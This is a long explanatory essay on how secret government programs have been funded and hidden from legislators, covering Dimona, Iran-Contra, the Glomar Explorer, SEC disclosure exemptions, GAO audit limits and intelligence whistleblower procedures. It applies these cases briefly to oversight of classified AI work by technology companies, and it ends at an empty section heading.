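David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister and defense minister, began looking into a nuclear weapons program in 1955. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the director general of the Defense Ministry. In October 1956, while France, Britain and Israel were secretly planning their attack on Egypt, Peres asked two French ministers for a reactor, and they agreed. A year later he signed a deal for a much larger one that could produce plutonium.

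The idea had almost no support at home. In *How Israel Went Nuclear*, an extract from his memoirs, Peres recalled that Levi Eshkol, the finance minister, promised the project "wouldn't see a penny" from him. Golda Meir, the foreign minister, feared it would damage relations with the United States. Peres and Ben-Gurion then telephoned some of Israel's most reliable donors around the world and asked them in confidence for money. By Peres's account, they soon raised half the cost of the reactor.

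Eshkol's refusal was the most immediate reason to go outside the budget. According to The National Interest's *The Inside Story of How Israel Built Nuclear Weapons*, Ben-Gurion also worried that the armed forces would object if he took the money from defense funds, because they were struggling to pay for a conventional army. The historian Avner Cohen emphasizes secrecy, speed and deniability. In *Israel's NC3 Profile* (2019), he explains that Ben-Gurion did not want the Cabinet to debate the project or learn its full extent. Most of the early funding came from outside the state budget, so ordinary accounting procedures did not apply to it. Attlee had kept his chancellor out of the decision to build a British bomb but still needed money that Parliament had voted, whereas Ben-Gurion went ahead with money from outside the budget after his finance minister refused.

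The donors probably paid much less than half of the final cost. Sputnik (2019), a Russian state news outlet, reported on Israeli documents in which the estimates kept rising. Peres put the cost of the reactor at about $53 million in April 1962. Two years later the Cabinet was discussing $60 million, and the minister Yigal Allon thought the true figure was three times that. An undated note by another minister, Abba Eban, mentioned $340 million. If the donors covered half of $53 million, they paid about 15% of Allon's figure and 8% of Eban's. The estimates may not all cover the same work, so these percentages are rough.

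West Germany may have paid for much of the rest. In 2026 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that it had secretly lent Israel nearly 2 billion marks between 1961 and 1973, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany 'secretly financed' much of Israel's Dimona nuclear project, report claims*. Officials described the loans as aid for "Negev development" (Dimona is in the Negev desert). They sent the money through a state development bank, with paperwork that referred to unnamed developing countries. A 1989 agreement reportedly turned the loans into what was effectively a gift.

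The first payment came in December 1961, so it does not contradict Cohen's account of the early years. But the planned total was $500 million, well above even Eban's figure. Either some of the money was spent on other things or the nuclear program cost more than any of these ministers thought.

### What the Cabinet and the Knesset learned

Cohen writes that Ben-Gurion bypassed almost all of his ministers and the oversight system of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. But Peres writes in his memoir that Eshkol, Meir and the head of the foreign relations committee objected as soon as he returned from France. The committee head feared the project would leave Israelis without bread. Both accounts can be right if a few senior politicians heard the proposal and most of the Cabinet did not. Eshkol's ministry certainly knew of the project later. In *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*,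 Cohen and Burr (2015) report that Addy Cohen, a senior Treasury official, told them the ministry's executives had discussed Dimona at a meeting under Eshkol.

Ben-Gurion told the Knesset about the reactor in December 1960, after foreign newspapers had reported it, but he gave members a misleading account of its purpose. He said it was "exclusively for peaceful purposes", although American intelligence agencies had concluded two weeks earlier that at least one of its major purposes was making plutonium for weapons.

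In the summer of 1962 Ben-Gurion finally let a small group of political leaders debate the project's strategy behind closed doors. He rejected a proposal to give the project more money and kept the army a conventional force, but he let the builders finish the nuclear facilities. Construction had been under way for about four years, so it was much easier for the leaders to influence how Israel used the project than whether it went ahead.

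Eban wrote his note sometime between 1963 and 1966. If ministers had known the cost in advance, he asked a colleague, "would we have voted for Dimona?" His question suggests that ministers approved the project at some stage but expected it to cost much less. Decades later, Peres acknowledged that he had run the project improperly and possibly illegally. He thought later oversight would have made it impossible to do this again.

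### The money for the Contras

The Contras were rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The CIA used money from Congress to arm them until support for the policy collapsed in 1984, partly because the agency had helped mine Nicaraguan harbors without properly telling Congress. The Boland Amendment, which Reagan signed on October 12, 1984, then cut off all funds for the Contras' military operations.

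Reagan had told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul", as his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, put it. The job went to Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North of the National Security Council, a White House advisory body. North recruited Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, who set up a private organization called "the Enterprise" with his business partner, Albert Hakim. The Enterprise had its own planes, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts.

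Two congressional committees jointly investigated the affair. The table gives the main sums from the American Presidency Project's *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987).

| Source | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---:|---|
| Foreign governments, June 1984 to early 1986 | $34 million | The Contras' own accounts at first, then the Enterprise |
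| Private donors, 1985 and 1986 | $2.7 million | The Enterprise or a Contra leader's account in Miami |
| Israeli advance for shipping missiles to Iran, November 1985 | More than $800,000 unspent | The Enterprise, to spend on the Contras |
| Sale of 1,000 antitank missiles to Iran, February 1986 | More than $6 million profit | Partly the Contras and other covert operations |
| Sale of antiaircraft missile parts to Iran, from May 1986 | More than $8 million profit | Partly the Contras and other covert operations |

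Saudi Arabia gave $32 million of the foreign money. The sultan of Brunei gave another $10 million at the request of a State Department official, but it never reached the Contras because the account number was wrong.

North and a fundraiser named Carl Channell collected about $10 million from private donors, some of whom were photographed with the President. Only about a quarter of this went to the Contras. Most of the rest paid salaries and expenses for Channell and his associates, but more than $1 million paid for a publicity campaign to reverse Congress's vote to stop funding the war, including television advertisements in the districts of undecided congressmen.

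The arms sales began as an attempt to free American hostages in Lebanon. The Enterprise bought missiles from the US government, sold them to Iran for more, and kept the difference. Together with the unspent Israeli advance, the two sales in the table brought in at least $14.8 million, and another sale followed in October 1986. Most of the profits never reached the Contras. North and his superior, John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, testified that they had not known this. The Enterprise had no outside auditor who could have told them.

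North testified that CIA director William Casey wanted to turn the Enterprise into a permanent organization that could run covert operations anywhere without congressional review. The committees treated this testimony with caution because Casey had died by then and North had an interest in showing that his superiors approved.

### What Congress was told

Members of Congress suspected what was happening and asked about it, unlike most members during the Manhattan Project. In the summer of 1985, newspapers reported that the council's staff was raising money for the Contras. McFarlane assured the committees in person and in writing that the staff was obeying the law. Poindexter repeated the assurance a year later, and North then told the House Intelligence Committee that he was not involved in fundraising. North later admitted that he had helped make false statements to Congress.

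The secrecy extended to members of the Cabinet. George Shultz, the secretary of state, had objected to asking other countries for money, so nobody told him when McFarlane accepted the first $8 million from Saudi Arabia. Most of the investigators concluded that the officials saw other people's knowledge of their actions "as a threat to their objectives" (Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987)).

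The officials had a legal argument that the Boland Amendment did not cover the National Security Council. The amendment applied to intelligence agencies, and a White House oversight board decided that the council was not one, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Some Republicans on the investigating committees, including then-Congressman Dick Cheney, agreed and also argued that Congress could not stop a president from asking other governments for help.

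This is less convincing because the council's staff did more than give advice. By 1986 they were running an air supply operation, the kind of work Congress had just removed the CIA from. The majority called the operation a "flagrant violation" of the Constitution's rule on appropriations. The committees stated the general principle that the government should conduct its affairs "only with funds appropriated by Congress", in a passage that White House lawyers copied into a file now at the Reagan Library.

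### How the two programs came to light

Neither program was exposed by a budget document or an audit. In July 1960 an employee of the American company that had built Israel's small, publicly declared research reactor told US diplomats about a second one. He had heard from an Israeli oil executive that the French were helping to build it. When the American ambassador flew nearby in September, Addy Cohen told him the site was a textile plant. By December American officials had photographs of the reactor dome, and leaks from Washington put the story in the newspapers.

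The Americans could have found out about Dimona sooner. Norway had told a US official in June 1959 that it was selling Israel heavy water, a material used in some reactors, but a memorandum about the sale did not get past mid-level officials. Cohen and Burr think that if Washington had discovered the project a year or two earlier, it might have pressed France and Norway into ending it.

The financing stayed hidden much longer than the reactor did. President Eisenhower told his advisers that the project had cost between $100 million and $200 million and that "we do not know where they have obtained the funds". Some of his officials suspected that Israel had diverted American aid or tax-deductible American donations to Jewish charities. They considered withholding aid, but apparently never did.

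The Contra operation started to become public on October 5, 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of Secord's planes and captured an American crew member. The administration denied any connection. In early November a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran. On November 22 a Justice Department official found a memorandum that North had failed to shred about the diversion of the profits, and the attorney general announced the diversion three days later.

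When a program is funded outside the budget, legislators have no budget entry to question, but donors, foreign governments and middlemen know the secret, and the government has little control over them. North testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about his operation. The committees concluded that he and his colleagues hid it mainly from Congress.

Congress held public hearings on Iran-Contra and published most of the sums within about a year of its exposure. After Dimona was revealed, however, Ben-Gurion kept to his story about peaceful research, and successive American presidents chose not to expose it. More than sixty years later, it is still uncertain who paid for Dimona.

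### The laws against off-budget money

Two general statutes are meant to stop American officials from raising money as Ben-Gurion did. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires them to deposit outside money in the Treasury, and the Antideficiency Act bans them from spending money Congress has not provided. Deliberately violating that ban is a crime, though prosecutors appear never to have brought a case.

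The receipts rule applies only to money that someone receives for the government. The first Saudi payments went straight to accounts the Contras controlled, so North's defenders could say that no official had received anything. That argument became harder to make after North took control of the funds in July 1985, and it was hardest to make about the profits on the missiles, which had been government property. In 1989 one of the Enterprise's companies pleaded guilty to stealing government property by diverting those profits. But the prosecutor dropped the main charges against North over the diversion because the administration would not release classified information needed for the trial.

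Foreign money can also reach the government lawfully. When Saudi Arabia and other allies helped pay for the 1991 Gulf War, their cash went into a special Treasury account, and the Pentagon could spend it only after Congress appropriated it.

Congress added narrower rules after Iran-Contra. A 1989 law barred US officials from giving foreign aid in exchange for another government doing something that American law expressly forbids those officials to do. Officials could still tell foreign governments what they would like to see happen, and a government that understood the hint could pay for it as long as it asked for nothing specific in return.

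The investigating committees had also wanted the legal definition of covert action to include requests to foreign governments or private citizens to act for the United States. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign a bill with similar wording in 1990, and Congress left it out of the 1991 law. That law does require the president to approve every covert action in writing and to state whether outsiders will help pay for it. It also requires intelligence agencies to report to congressional committees any activity they fund with money that Congress did not appropriate.

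These newer rules cover foreign aid, covert action and intelligence. Secretly building a reactor or a computer in the United States is not covert action, so a project like Dimona run outside the intelligence agencies would mostly be subject to the two older statutes.

None of these laws requires Congress to approve what a private company does with its own money when it is not acting for the government, because the company is not receiving money for the government and no official is spending any. AI companies pay for most of their work on frontier models this way. Congress normally gets a vote only when an agency wants to buy the result, and the agency may not need new money if the company offers its help for free. The Antideficiency Act generally bars officials from accepting voluntary services, but GAO has long allowed free services if the provider agrees in writing beforehand never to ask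 for payment.

The Enterprise was also formally private, but the committees treated its money as the government's because North directed how it was spent and much of it came from selling government missiles. That case would be much harder to make against a company that listened to officials but made its own decisions and sold its own products.

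## What companies doing classified work must tell their shareholders

A company that pays for its own research does not need Congress to approve the spending, but if it sells shares to the public it must report to its investors. The donors and middlemen who financed Dimona and the Contras outside the budget had no such duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to file regular accounts and disclose serious losses. Legislators do not control these reports, but they can read them without a security clearance.

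The government can keep secret work out of the reports and, under a less familiar law, out of a company's own books.

### The Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine armed with nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, in water more than 16,500 feet deep. In July 1969 the CIA took over the effort to raise it. The agency needed a huge ship that could stay over one spot for weeks without giving away its purpose. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project Azorian*, the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner of a deep-sea mining vessel, the Glomar Explorer.

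In a 1975 newspaper report that the CIA kept on file, officials explained why Hughes suited the role. He was famously secretive and interested in seabed mining, and his company Summa had experience with large construction projects. He also owned all of Summa, so it had no outside shareholders to ask where its money came from.

Global Marine, another company that provided the commercial cover, did have outside shareholders. According to Maritime Reporter (1974), its stock traded on the New York Stock Exchange in July 1974, the month the ship reached the wreck.

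Public records repeated the cover story about who owned the Glomar Explorer. According to Shipscribe, a ship reference site, a 1973 listing named Global Marine as the owner and a 1977 register named Summa. Officials said Hughes held the title only under trust agreements with the government. Officials also disguised the payments. Bennett (2024) quotes a CIA finance director's sworn statement in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* that officials used intermediaries "to break the payor-payee chain" leading back to the Treasury.

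It is unclear what Global Marine told its shareholders or the SEC about this work, but the cover story certainly misled other investors. The trade article *Undersea mining's bizarre origins*, which relays a BBC report, says the story set off a frenzy in the shares of supposed undersea mining companies. Those investors owned no part of the project, but the cover story seems to have helped persuade them that seabed mining was a real business.

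Honest company accounts might not have revealed the project's troubles either. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) reports that cost overruns nearly ended the project in August 1971. The following year, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other senior defense officials recommended stopping it, partly because of the rising cost, but President Nixon let it continue. The Treasury paid, so the overruns would not necessarily have caused the companies losses.

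The ship recovered only part of the submarine in August 1974, and newspapers exposed the operation early the next year. Estimates of its cost range from $350 million to $500 million. The CIA still refused to release the amounts or the contractors' names. One official argued that naming the companies would make others less willing to help, and an appeals court upheld the secrecy in 1981.

### The exemption for books and records

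The U.S. *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* is best known for banning bribes to foreign officials. It also requires companies that have securities registered with the SEC, or that must file reports with it, to keep records that "accurately and fairly reflect" their transactions in reasonable detail. These companies must also have internal controls, such as checks that managers have approved payments and that recorded assets exist.

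These duties created a problem for any listed company that provided cover for the CIA. Recording the real customer would reveal the secret to its bookkeepers and outside auditors, but recording a false one would break the law. The explanation accompanying the SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), an early draft of an exemption, made much the same point.

Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, took no position on the bribery rules but strongly supported the exemption. He told the White House budget office in *Letter to Mr. James M. Frey from Stansfield Turner* (1977) that without the exemption, the law would expose the agency's lawful work with American corporations. The CIA's general counsel later wrote that Congress had adopted the exemption "at CIA's urging".

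The exemption became section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act. With authority from the President, the head of an agency responsible for national security can give a cooperating company a specific written directive that sets out the facts and circumstances it covers. The company then has no duty or liability under the Act's paragraph on records and controls for what it does under that directive.

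A directive expires after one year unless the agency renews it in writing. The agency must keep a complete file of its directives and, every October 1, send the two intelligence committees a summary of the matters covered by directives in force during the previous year.

The early draft covered only cases in which proper records would be likely to disclose classified information, and it would have required the President to review the directives every year and certify that they complied with the law. Congress dropped both conditions but gave the intelligence committees a role, which they did not have in the draft. Even so, the agency's summary does not have to name the companies or give any amounts.

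The CIA soon began using the exemption. *Report to Congressional Oversight Committees Regarding Exemption Directives* (Lapham 1978), a memorandum by the agency's general counsel, says an agency survey had identified six categories of confidential relationships with companies that would need directives. On April 4, 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, authorized directives in all six. By September the CIA was preparing a "significant number" of them. A senior official at each company signed to acknowledge receipt, and Lapham's office kept most of the originals.

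Nobody outside the CIA had to review individual directives. The first annual letters to the committees were to summarize the "kinds of matters" involved. Members could learn from such a summary that some companies' books were incomplete, but not which companies or by how much. They could ask for more detail, and unlike most legislators faced with a secret program, they had a yearly reminder to do so.

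### The 2006 delegation

On May 5, 2006, President George W. Bush assigned his role in this process to John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence. The Federal Register's *Memorandum of May 5, 2006* (2006) is easy to overlook because it cites the clause by number and does not mention companies or accounting. Dawn Kopecki, a *BusinessWeek* reporter, learned of it from a source in securities law.

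In Marketplace's *Negroponte given power to waive SEC rules* (2006), Kopecki said the White House believed no president had delegated this power before. Lapham's memorandum casts some doubt on that because Brzezinski gave the authorization in 1978, although he may have been passing on Carter's decision.

The timing drew suspicion because six days after Bush signed the memorandum, *USA Today* reported that three telephone companies had given the NSA huge numbers of customers' calling records. The White House would not say whether any of them had received an exemption. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, speculated that defense contractors might want an exemption to hide secret assignments, according to Talking Biz News' *SEC filings may not be as good in disclosure* (2006). None of this proves that a telephone company or defense contractor received one.

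The delegation moved the decision from the President to the official who coordinates the intelligence agencies, which are among the agencies most likely to want directives. It did not change what a directive could do. The exemption still appears in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act 15 USC 78m* (2020).

### Public filings and fraud

A directive lifts only the duties in a single paragraph of the law, which covers records and internal controls. Kopecki overstated the power by describing it as a general exemption from reporting and accounting requirements. Since 1988 a separate paragraph has banned anyone from knowingly falsifying those records. The exemption does not mention that ban, so it is uncertain how far a directive would protect a company that deliberately invented a customer.

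A directive also does not excuse a company from filing annual and quarterly reports. An older SEC rule, Rule 0-6, prohibits companies from including classified information in those reports. If a company leaves something out for this reason, it must get a statement from the responsible agency that the material is classified, or that the agency is still deciding. The company files that statement in place of the missing material, so the SEC knows that something was left out.

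Neither the directive nor the SEC rule permits fraud. Companies may not make false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, or leave out facts investors need to avoid being misled by their other statements. A contractor can withhold the name of a secret aircraft, but it can't report a profit on the contract when it expects a loss. According to the explanation attached to the 1977 draft, the exemption should not stop the SEC from investigating misuse.

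Proving fraud could still be difficult. The Supreme Court refused to decide part of the A-12 dispute because doing so would have exposed military secrets, and a shareholder's lawsuit could raise the same problem. But a contractor can often obey both secrecy and disclosure rules by publishing the financial effect of a secret program without describing the program.

### Lockheed Martin's $950 million loss

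In July 2025, Lockheed Martin reported a loss of $950 million on a classified program in its aeronautics division. That was the largest part of about $1.6 billion in program losses for the quarter. The company named the other main programs, which supplied helicopters to Canada and Turkey. Its quarterly net profit fell to $342 million, from about $1.6 billion a year earlier.

The $950 million covered more than Lockheed spent in those three months. When a contractor expects a contract to cost more than it will bring in, accounting rules require it to record the whole expected loss at once. If the estimate later gets worse, the contractor records the increase.

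Suppose a contract pays $5 billion and the company expects costs of $5.4 billion. The company records a loss of $400 million. If the expected cost then rises to $6.35 billion, it records another $950 million loss. A $2 billion contract would produce the same two losses if its expected cost rose from $2.4 billion to $3.35 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader could not work out the size of Lockheed's contract from its loss.

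Readers could still learn that the program existed and was going badly, which Lockheed blamed on problems with design, integration and testing. The trouble was not new, since Lockheed had also recorded a loss of about $410 million on classified aeronautics work in the last quarter of 2024. Readers could also see that the company was bearing at least part of the extra cost, which meant the government had not agreed to pay whatever the work required.

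Readers of Lockheed's disclosure could not tell what the product was, although the division's name suggests an aircraft. They also could not tell how many the government wanted, how late the work was or how much the government would pay in total. The total matters most for an appropriation, and Lockheed's loss did not show it.

The accounts did show how well the work was going. A legislature usually has to learn this from a program's managers, who can be too optimistic, as they were about the A-12. Lockheed's executives had a legal reason to be more careful with investors. Within days of the July announcement, a shareholder sued the company, alleging that it had misled investors about its controls and its ability to deliver on its contracts. The lawsuit did not establish that Lockheed had misled them.

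How much legislators can learn from company accounts depends on the type of contract. If the government had agreed to reimburse all of Lockheed's costs, taxpayers would have paid the same $950 million and the company would have had no loss to report. The accounts are therefore least useful when the government pays for the whole overrun.

### AI developers

Several companies that develop frontier AI models, or finance and host them, have been publicly traded for years, including Google's parent company, Alphabet, as well as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still private at the end of 2025, although news organizations had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for possible share sales. A company can submit draft registration documents to the SEC confidentially. It doesn't have to publish them until 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares to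 investors, so its plans may be well advanced before outsiders see any accounts.

A company's classified AI work may not be visible to shareholders even if the company is publicly traded. Alphabet reported about $43 billion in Google Cloud revenue for 2024 but gave no separate figure for classified contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Even if Google received the full amount in a single year, it would be less than half of one percent of Google Cloud's 2024 revenue. Few investors would consider that important, so Alphabet could probably leave it out of its accounts even if none of the work were secret.

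Lockheed earns most of its money from the US government, and a bad classified contract can wipe out much of a quarter's profit. An AI company with a huge commercial business, however, could lose money on a government project without the loss standing out.

Private companies disclose even less. The 1977 rules on records and controls apply only to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC. A private AI developer in neither group would not need a directive to disguise a government customer in its books, so there would be no directive to report to the intelligence committees in October. Its investors might insist on detailed accounts, but they would get them under private agreements, and members of Congress could not simply look them up.

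## Auditors and whistleblowers as a way into secret programs

Lockheed Martin's investors could learn that a classified program was losing money, but not what the program was. Government auditors and people who work on a secret program can find out much more. Federal law gives auditors a right to most agency records, and since 1998 it has given intelligence workers a way to take complaints to Congress. But the executive branch controls at least one step in each process.

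### GAO and the intelligence agencies

Every federal agency, including the CIA, must give GAO information about its activities, organization and finances. If an agency takes unreasonably long, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can send a written demand, and the agency's head then has 20 days to respond. After that GAO can usually sue.

GAO did not yet have the power to sue when Comptroller General Elmer Staats asked for it in testimony on the *Federal Accounting and Auditing Act of 1978* (Staats, 1978). He complained that some agencies delayed simply out of "indifference or intransigence". He also wanted to audit money that officials account for with only a signed certificate. Researchers had found about $23.5 million of it in 1977 outside the intelligence agencies, and Staats thought the CIA probably used such funds most.

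In 1980, Congress gave the General Accounting Office (GAO) the power to sue agencies for records and to audit spending backed only by an official's certification, with large exceptions for intelligence. In *Central Intelligence Agency* (Hinton, 2001), a GAO official explained that the office cannot sue for records of activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It also cannot audit money that the CIA's director certifies under the CIA Act of 1949. GAO therefore has a right to many CIA records but cannot enforce it.

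The CIA at first allowed GAO to audit it. After 1949 its director asked the auditors to keep checking ordinary payments backed by vouchers. In the late 1950s GAO proposed to examine whether CIA programs were efficient and effective, and the agency agreed but restricted what the auditors could see. In 1961 the Comptroller General concluded that GAO had too little access to do the job. The following year the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee agreed that GAO should withdraw, and it stopped auditing the CIA altogether.

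By 2001 GAO was mostly asking the CIA for its views on foreign threats, which the agency often supplied within weeks. The CIA was much less helpful when a request looked like oversight. When GAO reviewed how the agencies estimated missile threats, the CIA refused to meet GAO staff, and officials from three departments said the CIA had asked them not to cooperate. Many GAO employees had the necessary clearances, so secrecy alone does not explain the refusal. Hinton acknowledged that GAO had chosen not to press the matter because Congress, and the intelligence committees in particular, rarely asked for such work.

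Some members of Congress tried to strengthen GAO's position in the intelligence bill for 2010, but the Obama administration threatened a veto. According to McClanahan (2024), a lawyer who criticized the outcome in testimony to Congress, the final law was a compromise. It told the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, to consult the Comptroller General and write the rules on GAO's access to those agencies.

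ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) contains those rules. Agencies must consider each request individually and may not refuse one merely because it concerns a program in the national intelligence budget. But they should generally withhold information within the intelligence committees' purview if GAO wants it for an audit of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities", which include intelligence funding. Agencies may not share information on covert action or on sources and methods at all.

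The agency that produced the information decides whether to release it. The agency must explain a refusal in writing and send ODNI a copy, but the directive provides for appeals only within that agency. An auditor who suspected that a spy satellite's cost was hidden in another account would be asking about the subject these rules most clearly protect.

### GAO and special access programs

GAO has generally had more success at the Pentagon. Its *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986) found that Lockheed managed classified documents well in its regular programs but not in the special access program, where it could not account for some of them. Two years later GAO reported that the Pentagon kept no central list of its special access programs and could not determine how many it had.

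A 2010 Pentagon directive said that GAO staff "shall be granted" access to special access programs if they had the right clearance and the head of the Pentagon's central office for these programs agreed, after consulting the senior members of a defense or intelligence committee. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* pointed out that the Pentagon was permitting access that the White House was then trying to keep out of law.

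Under the current instruction, from 2024, officials "may" grant access but don't have to, and they can do so only for specific projects. The central office must first consult the committees' senior members unless a law has already assigned GAO the work. An audit therefore needs a project, cleared staff, the Pentagon's approval and someone who knows enough about the program to ask for an audit.

Officials can also delay an audit without refusing it. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) examined three cases in which GAO had asked for highly sensitive records, including war plans. The Pentagon took 10 to 23 months to provide them. GAO never sent the formal demand that would have started the 20-day response period.

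Delays this long seem to be rare. GAO had 741 reviews involving the Pentagon in about three years and named only five with serious access problems. But few of those reviews would have required such sensitive records, so the low rate is weak evidence of how the Pentagon treats requests for them. GAO may have avoided formal demands to preserve a good working relationship, since it will need the same officials' help on its next audit.

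The Pentagon's inspector general has stronger access. Under department rules, only the secretary of defense can block the office from seeing a record, however secret, according to FAS's *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info*. This access let the office audit Timber Wind. But the President can remove inspectors general, and *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20.

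### The 1998 whistleblower procedure

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. Complaints originally went to the inspector general of the person's own agency. A 2010 law created an inspector general who covers all the intelligence agencies and follows much the same procedure.

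An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. A difference of opinion about policy does not qualify. Lying to Congress or deliberately withholding important facts from it about an intelligence activity also qualifies, so an employee who believes an agency is illegally hiding a program has grounds to complain.

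| Step | Time allowed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The employee complains to the inspector general | No limit | The employee knows too little to recognize a problem |
| The inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible | 14 days | The inspector general cannot confirm it |
| The agency head, or the director of national intelligence, sends a credible complaint to the intelligence committees | 7 days | The official denies that it qualifies |
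| If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may go to the committees directly | No limit | The official does not say how to do so securely |

An employee who skips these steps and gives classified details to a newspaper, or to a member of Congress who isn't cleared to see them, risks prosecution or dismissal. The procedure is meant for intelligence activities, so someone working on a secret bomber would normally go to the Pentagon's inspector general under other rules.

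### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about a telephone call in which President Trump had asked the president of Ukraine, as a "favor", to announce investigations involving Democrats. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, took the full 14 days allowed for his review and decided that the complaint was credible and urgent. On August 26 he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence.

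Maguire had until September 2 to forward the complaint. Instead he consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the President's call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. On that reading, the complaint was not an urgent concern and the seven-day deadline did not apply. Atkinson disagreed, but he had no power to send the complaint himself. On September 9 he told the intelligence committees that it existed, without revealing its contents.

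That was enough for the House committee to issue a subpoena and for the dispute to become public. The committees received the complaint on September 25, which was 23 days after the original deadline, and it helped start Trump's first impeachment. The Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and he fired Atkinson two months later.

Congress later gave the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which should prevent another director from using Maguire's argument. The episode is still disputed. In April 2026 ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* accused Atkinson of aggressively promoting a false story. But the White House's own record of the call, published in 2019, includes the request for a favor.

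### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In 2025 another intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It alleged that distribution of a highly classified report had been restricted for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime for the same reason. The classified report described an intercepted call between two foreign nationals about a person close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*.

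The employee completed the complaint on May 21. On June 4 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. Five days later, after seeing new evidence, she found that the allegation about distribution did not appear credible. In a letter published by Whistleblower Aid (2026), the employee's lawyers say that nobody told their client about this second finding until the following February.

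Neither finding removed the employee's right to go to the committees. On June 6 the employee asked for instructions on how to contact them securely, which the law requires the director to provide. The inspector general's office reminded Gabbard's lawyers at least once a month, but no instructions came. Her general counsel later pointed out that the law sets no deadline for providing them. Whistleblower Aid conceded that this might be "technically correct" but argued that the director could not take unlimited time.

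Gabbard denied hiding the complaint and called the accusation a lie. In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said it had to stay in a safe because the complainant had included highly sensitive intelligence. The complainant's lawyers replied that their client had first submitted a single page without such material, and that investigators had then asked for the rest.

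The intelligence was unusually sensitive. Christopher Fox, who had since become inspector general, wrote that officials would ordinarily have described it only orally, to the Gang of Eight. But on February 2, 2026, he took the complaint to those leaders, who could read it but not keep it or take notes. Gabbard's office could presumably have arranged the same thing the previous summer, so the need for security does not explain the eight-month delay.

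The complaint may have been weak. Fox said he would not have considered it an urgent concern if the decision had been his, and Republicans in Congress rejected it (PBS, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). But the procedure exists partly so that members of Congress can judge complaints for themselves, and they could not fully judge this one. When some of the eight leaders asked for the underlying intelligence report, Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential.

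The senior Democrats on the two committees called this unprecedented and said that, as of late February, the complainant still had no instructions for contacting the committees (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). A complaint can therefore reach Congress without the evidence needed to test it.

### Reprisals and the gaps for contractors

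Despite its name, the 1998 act did not protect whistleblowers from reprisals, and the main law protecting federal whistleblowers excluded the intelligence agencies. In 2012 President Obama barred those agencies from firing lawful whistleblowers or revoking their security clearances in retaliation, and Congress put similar rules into law in 2014.

These protections rely heavily on the executive branch. A whistleblower who suffers a reprisal can complain to an inspector general and then request a review by a panel of three other inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. Whistleblowers generally cannot go to court. Employees continue to allege retaliation. In May 2026, James Erdman, a career CIA officer, told a Senate committee about reprisals and the agency's "refusal to comply with lawful oversight", and Senator Grassley took the matter to the inspector general (Grassley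 2026).

Contractors' employees got comparable protection from reprisals only in 2018, and it is harder to enforce. An agency can order its own office to reinstate someone but has less control over whom a private company employs. A company may also have no work for an engineer who has lost access to a secret program. In 1993 GAO testified that the executive order that let contractors' employees contest decisions about their access to classified information did not mention special access programs.

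A separate law gives more protection to people who work for ordinary defense contractors. They can report serious mismanagement, illegality or danger to a member of Congress, an inspector general or GAO, and they can sue if they suffer a reprisal that the Pentagon does not remedy. But the law excludes contractors' work for the intelligence agencies, so two engineers at the same company could have very different rights depending on which customer their work is for.

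Companies may also become more cautious about contact with Congress. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) reports that an executive order of November 20, 2026, directed agencies to consider canceling a company's contracts if the company fails to tell the White House about congressional requests for information or ignores White House instructions about what to withhold. The order may not apply directly to whistleblowers, who usually approach Congress without being asked, but it still gives managers a strong financial reason to discourage their staff from talking to committees.

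### David Grusch and the alien craft

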